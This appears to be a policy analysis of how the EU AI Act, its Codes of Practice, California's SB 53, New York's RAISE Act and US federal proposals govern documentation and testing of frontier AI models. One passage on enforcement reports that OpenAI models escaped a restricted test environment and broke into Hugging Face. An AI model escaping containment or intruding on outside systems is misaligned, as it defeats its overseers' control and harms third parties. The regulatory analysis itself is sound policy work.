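The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly what researchers call a foundation model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires developers to keep technical documentation, give it to regulators on request, and inform companies that build the model into their own products. Developers have to publish only a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The article doesn't require them to publish a model card.

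Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a documentation form. Like the transparency reports that Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024, the form has a fixed list of items, so a developer can't leave out unfavorable information without the omission being noticeable.

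The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* specifies who receives each item. Some examples:

| Item | EU AI Office | National regulators | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Main steps and choices in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
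| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |
| Methods for detecting bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The form has no field for test results. A developer has to report energy use to two significant figures and the size of the test data, but not how the model performed on that data or how often it gives a wrong answer.

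The Act itself is less clear about whether developers must document evaluation results for every general-purpose model. Article 53 seems to require this, since it describes the documentation as "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". But Annex XI, which lists the minimum contents, mentions evaluation results only for the largest models (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A regulator could probably rely on Article 53 to demand results from a smaller developer, but the form gives that developer no reason to have them ready.

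Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists the minimum information that developers must give companies that build on their models, and evaluation results aren't on the list. However, Article 53 entitles these companies to information that gives "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A developer that has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must answer requests for further information needed for this purpose within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

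A bank could use this rule to ask how often a model calls the wrong tool, arguing that it needs the figure to understand the model's limitations. The developer might answer that the figure is a trade secret, which the Act protects, or that it has never measured this. The chapter doesn't require the developer to run a new test.

Many open-weight models are exempt from both sets of documentation. The exemption applies if the licence is free and open-source and the developer publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model is in the Act's highest risk class. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose would therefore remain voluntary for most of the models it is meant for.

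### Testing the largest models

The highest class is for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would therefore need about

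6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This model would exceed the European threshold but fall well below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Neither threshold depends on how many people use the model or what they use it for, so a smaller model that answers medical questions for millions of patients could fall below both.

*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires developers above the European threshold to test their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Annex XI requires the documentation to include the results, the criteria and metrics, and the method for identifying limitations, but it doesn't mention sample sizes or confidence intervals.

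Article 55 comes close to requiring a repeatable method by referring to standardised protocols, but consistent practices were only beginning to emerge in early 2026, according to NIST. Dhar and colleagues want developers to include this evidence in their evaluation reports, where other researchers could see which protocols they used.

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Signatories must test whether a model could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation or loss of control, and send the AI Office a report on each model. The tests must be valid and reproducible. The chapter's examples of good evidence include large enough samples, checks of statistical significance and successful replication by independent researchers. But the developer's overall estimate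 of a risk can be qualitative, such as "moderate".

A separate appendix covers elicitation. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, testers must use state-of-the-art methods that match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. A test that allows one attempt per task would be hard to defend if a real attacker could make a hundred attempts.

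The chapter also goes further than the Act on what would stop a release. A signatory must define risk levels in advance and can put the model on the market only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would undermine its justification. This requirement resembles the falsification conditions in STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

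Developers must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and the chapter mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration. A developer can know that accuracy only if it has compared earlier forecasts with real use, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. The Code therefore gives developers a reason to make this comparison but doesn't require it.

These rules have two large gaps. Each developer sets its own risk levels, so two companies could get the same result, make opposite decisions, and both comply. Outsiders may also never see the report, because signatories have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

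Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed, or the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points to a shortage of such evaluators, so developers may be able to use the second exception often.

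Companies can also decline to sign the code of practice. As of January 2026, Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The EU AI Act still applies to them, but they have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

### European enforcement since August 2026

The documentation and testing duties began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can demand documents, test a model itself and require changes. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

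Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1.

The European Commission describes technical dialogues with developers as "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers in reserve. These dialogues may get regulators useful information faster than a legal dispute would, but they could also allow a developer to correct a serious weakness in its testing without its customers hearing of it.

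The AI Office used its formal powers on 24 August to send its first requests for information. More than 30 companies received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

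Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission asked leading developers what access they give outside evaluators, how they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Their answers could show whether developers' tests match what happens after release, but the Commission has to keep the answers confidential.

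The first big dispute over the EU AI Act concerns unreleased models. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that this left enforcement unclear in the case of the break-in. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

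The disagreement matters for testing in general because the most dangerous tests take place before release. If the exemption covers these tests, a developer could be required to document a test's results without being responsible under the Act for harm the test caused.

In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU, and how they had changed their risk assessments. As of 6 December, it was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

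In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other groups object that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results and claims about computation. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, so it can't repeat every developer's tests. But it could rerun a few at random, which would give all developers a reason to report accurately.

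### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits.

*California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. In the law, the California Legislature finds that smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risk one day and require further legislation.

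Every covered developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. The report must give the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A smaller developer could meet these requirements without reporting any tests.

Large developers have to add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. This information can be part of a model card or system card. The law therefore requires some of the content of those documents, and it rules out long delays in publishing it. A developer would probably be breaking the law if it released a model above the threshold today the way Gemini 2.5 Pro was released in 2025, with free public access weeks before its card.

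The duty to summarise results gives developers wide discretion. A rating of "low" with no probability, like Anthropic's for misalignment, appears to satisfy it. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should discourage developers from inventing good results, but it may also make their statements vaguer. A regulator could check a published rate of 0.01% against the developer's records, but would find it much harder to prove that a rate described only as "low" was false.

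SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly. The term covers certain incidents, such as an attack with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Invented references, biased answers and unauthorised card replacements fall outside it, however often they occur.

Large developers also have to publish a safety framework and update it every year, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses third parties to assess risks, and how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The company has to follow its own framework, including any precise threshold it sets, but vague thresholds also satisfy the law.

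Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill (*SB 53*, 2025). Large developers must also send the office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

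European regulators can demand much more evidence than California's can, but the public gets more evidence in California than in Europe. Buyers in either place can read the published cards, so California's rule on when to publish them probably also helps European buyers.

### New York

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

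The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter on two points. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. "Unreasonable" is not a numerical threshold, but a court could have asked what evidence the developer had, and the test records would have provided some of it.

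New York's amended RAISE Act relies on safety frameworks that developers publish. It differs from California's law mainly in enforcement. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Faster reports may reveal that a test missed something, without improving the test itself. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties reach $3 million for repeated violations.

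### Federal access and proposals for mandatory tests

In June 2026 a presidential order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, concluded that this amounts to licensing in practice.

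The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers' customers therefore can't know which tests the government runs or what result would lead it to ask for a delay. Even if the standard is strict, developers can't design their own tests to meet it while it is secret, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats companies alike.

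Thirty days would be an improvement on the four AISI had for GPT-6.2 Astra. Even with a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra, testers could complete about 17 typical runs in sequence instead of two. But "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, and evaluators need a guaranteed minimum to plan around.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait might let a review like METR's, which took 67 days to appear, affect the decision to use the model this way.

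David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The worry is that established companies will support rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The worry is fair because even one test network like AISI's takes months to build. Limiting the duties to companies above a high revenue threshold, as California does, would address much of it.

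In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Safety advocates consider it weaker than the main bill already there, The Next Web reported. Under the draft, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

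The standard of proof may be the draft's biggest weakness. Even a result as clear as AISI's shows only what a model can do with its safeguards off, and a developer could argue that the safeguards make a catastrophe unlikely. To persuade a court, the government would need to know how often the safeguards fail against determined attackers, and none of the laws in force requires developers to measure this.
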